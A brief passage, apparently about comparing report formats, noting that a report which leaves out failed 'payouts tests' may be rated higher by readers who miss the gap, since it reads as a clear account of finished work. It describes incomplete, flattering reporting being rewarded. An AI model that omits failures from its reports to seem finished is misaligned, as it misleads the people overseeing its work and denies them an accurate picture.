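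Readers can't mark a report down for a gap they haven't noticed. Someone who missed the payouts tests may well rate Format A higher, because as far as they know it was a short, clear account of a finished job.
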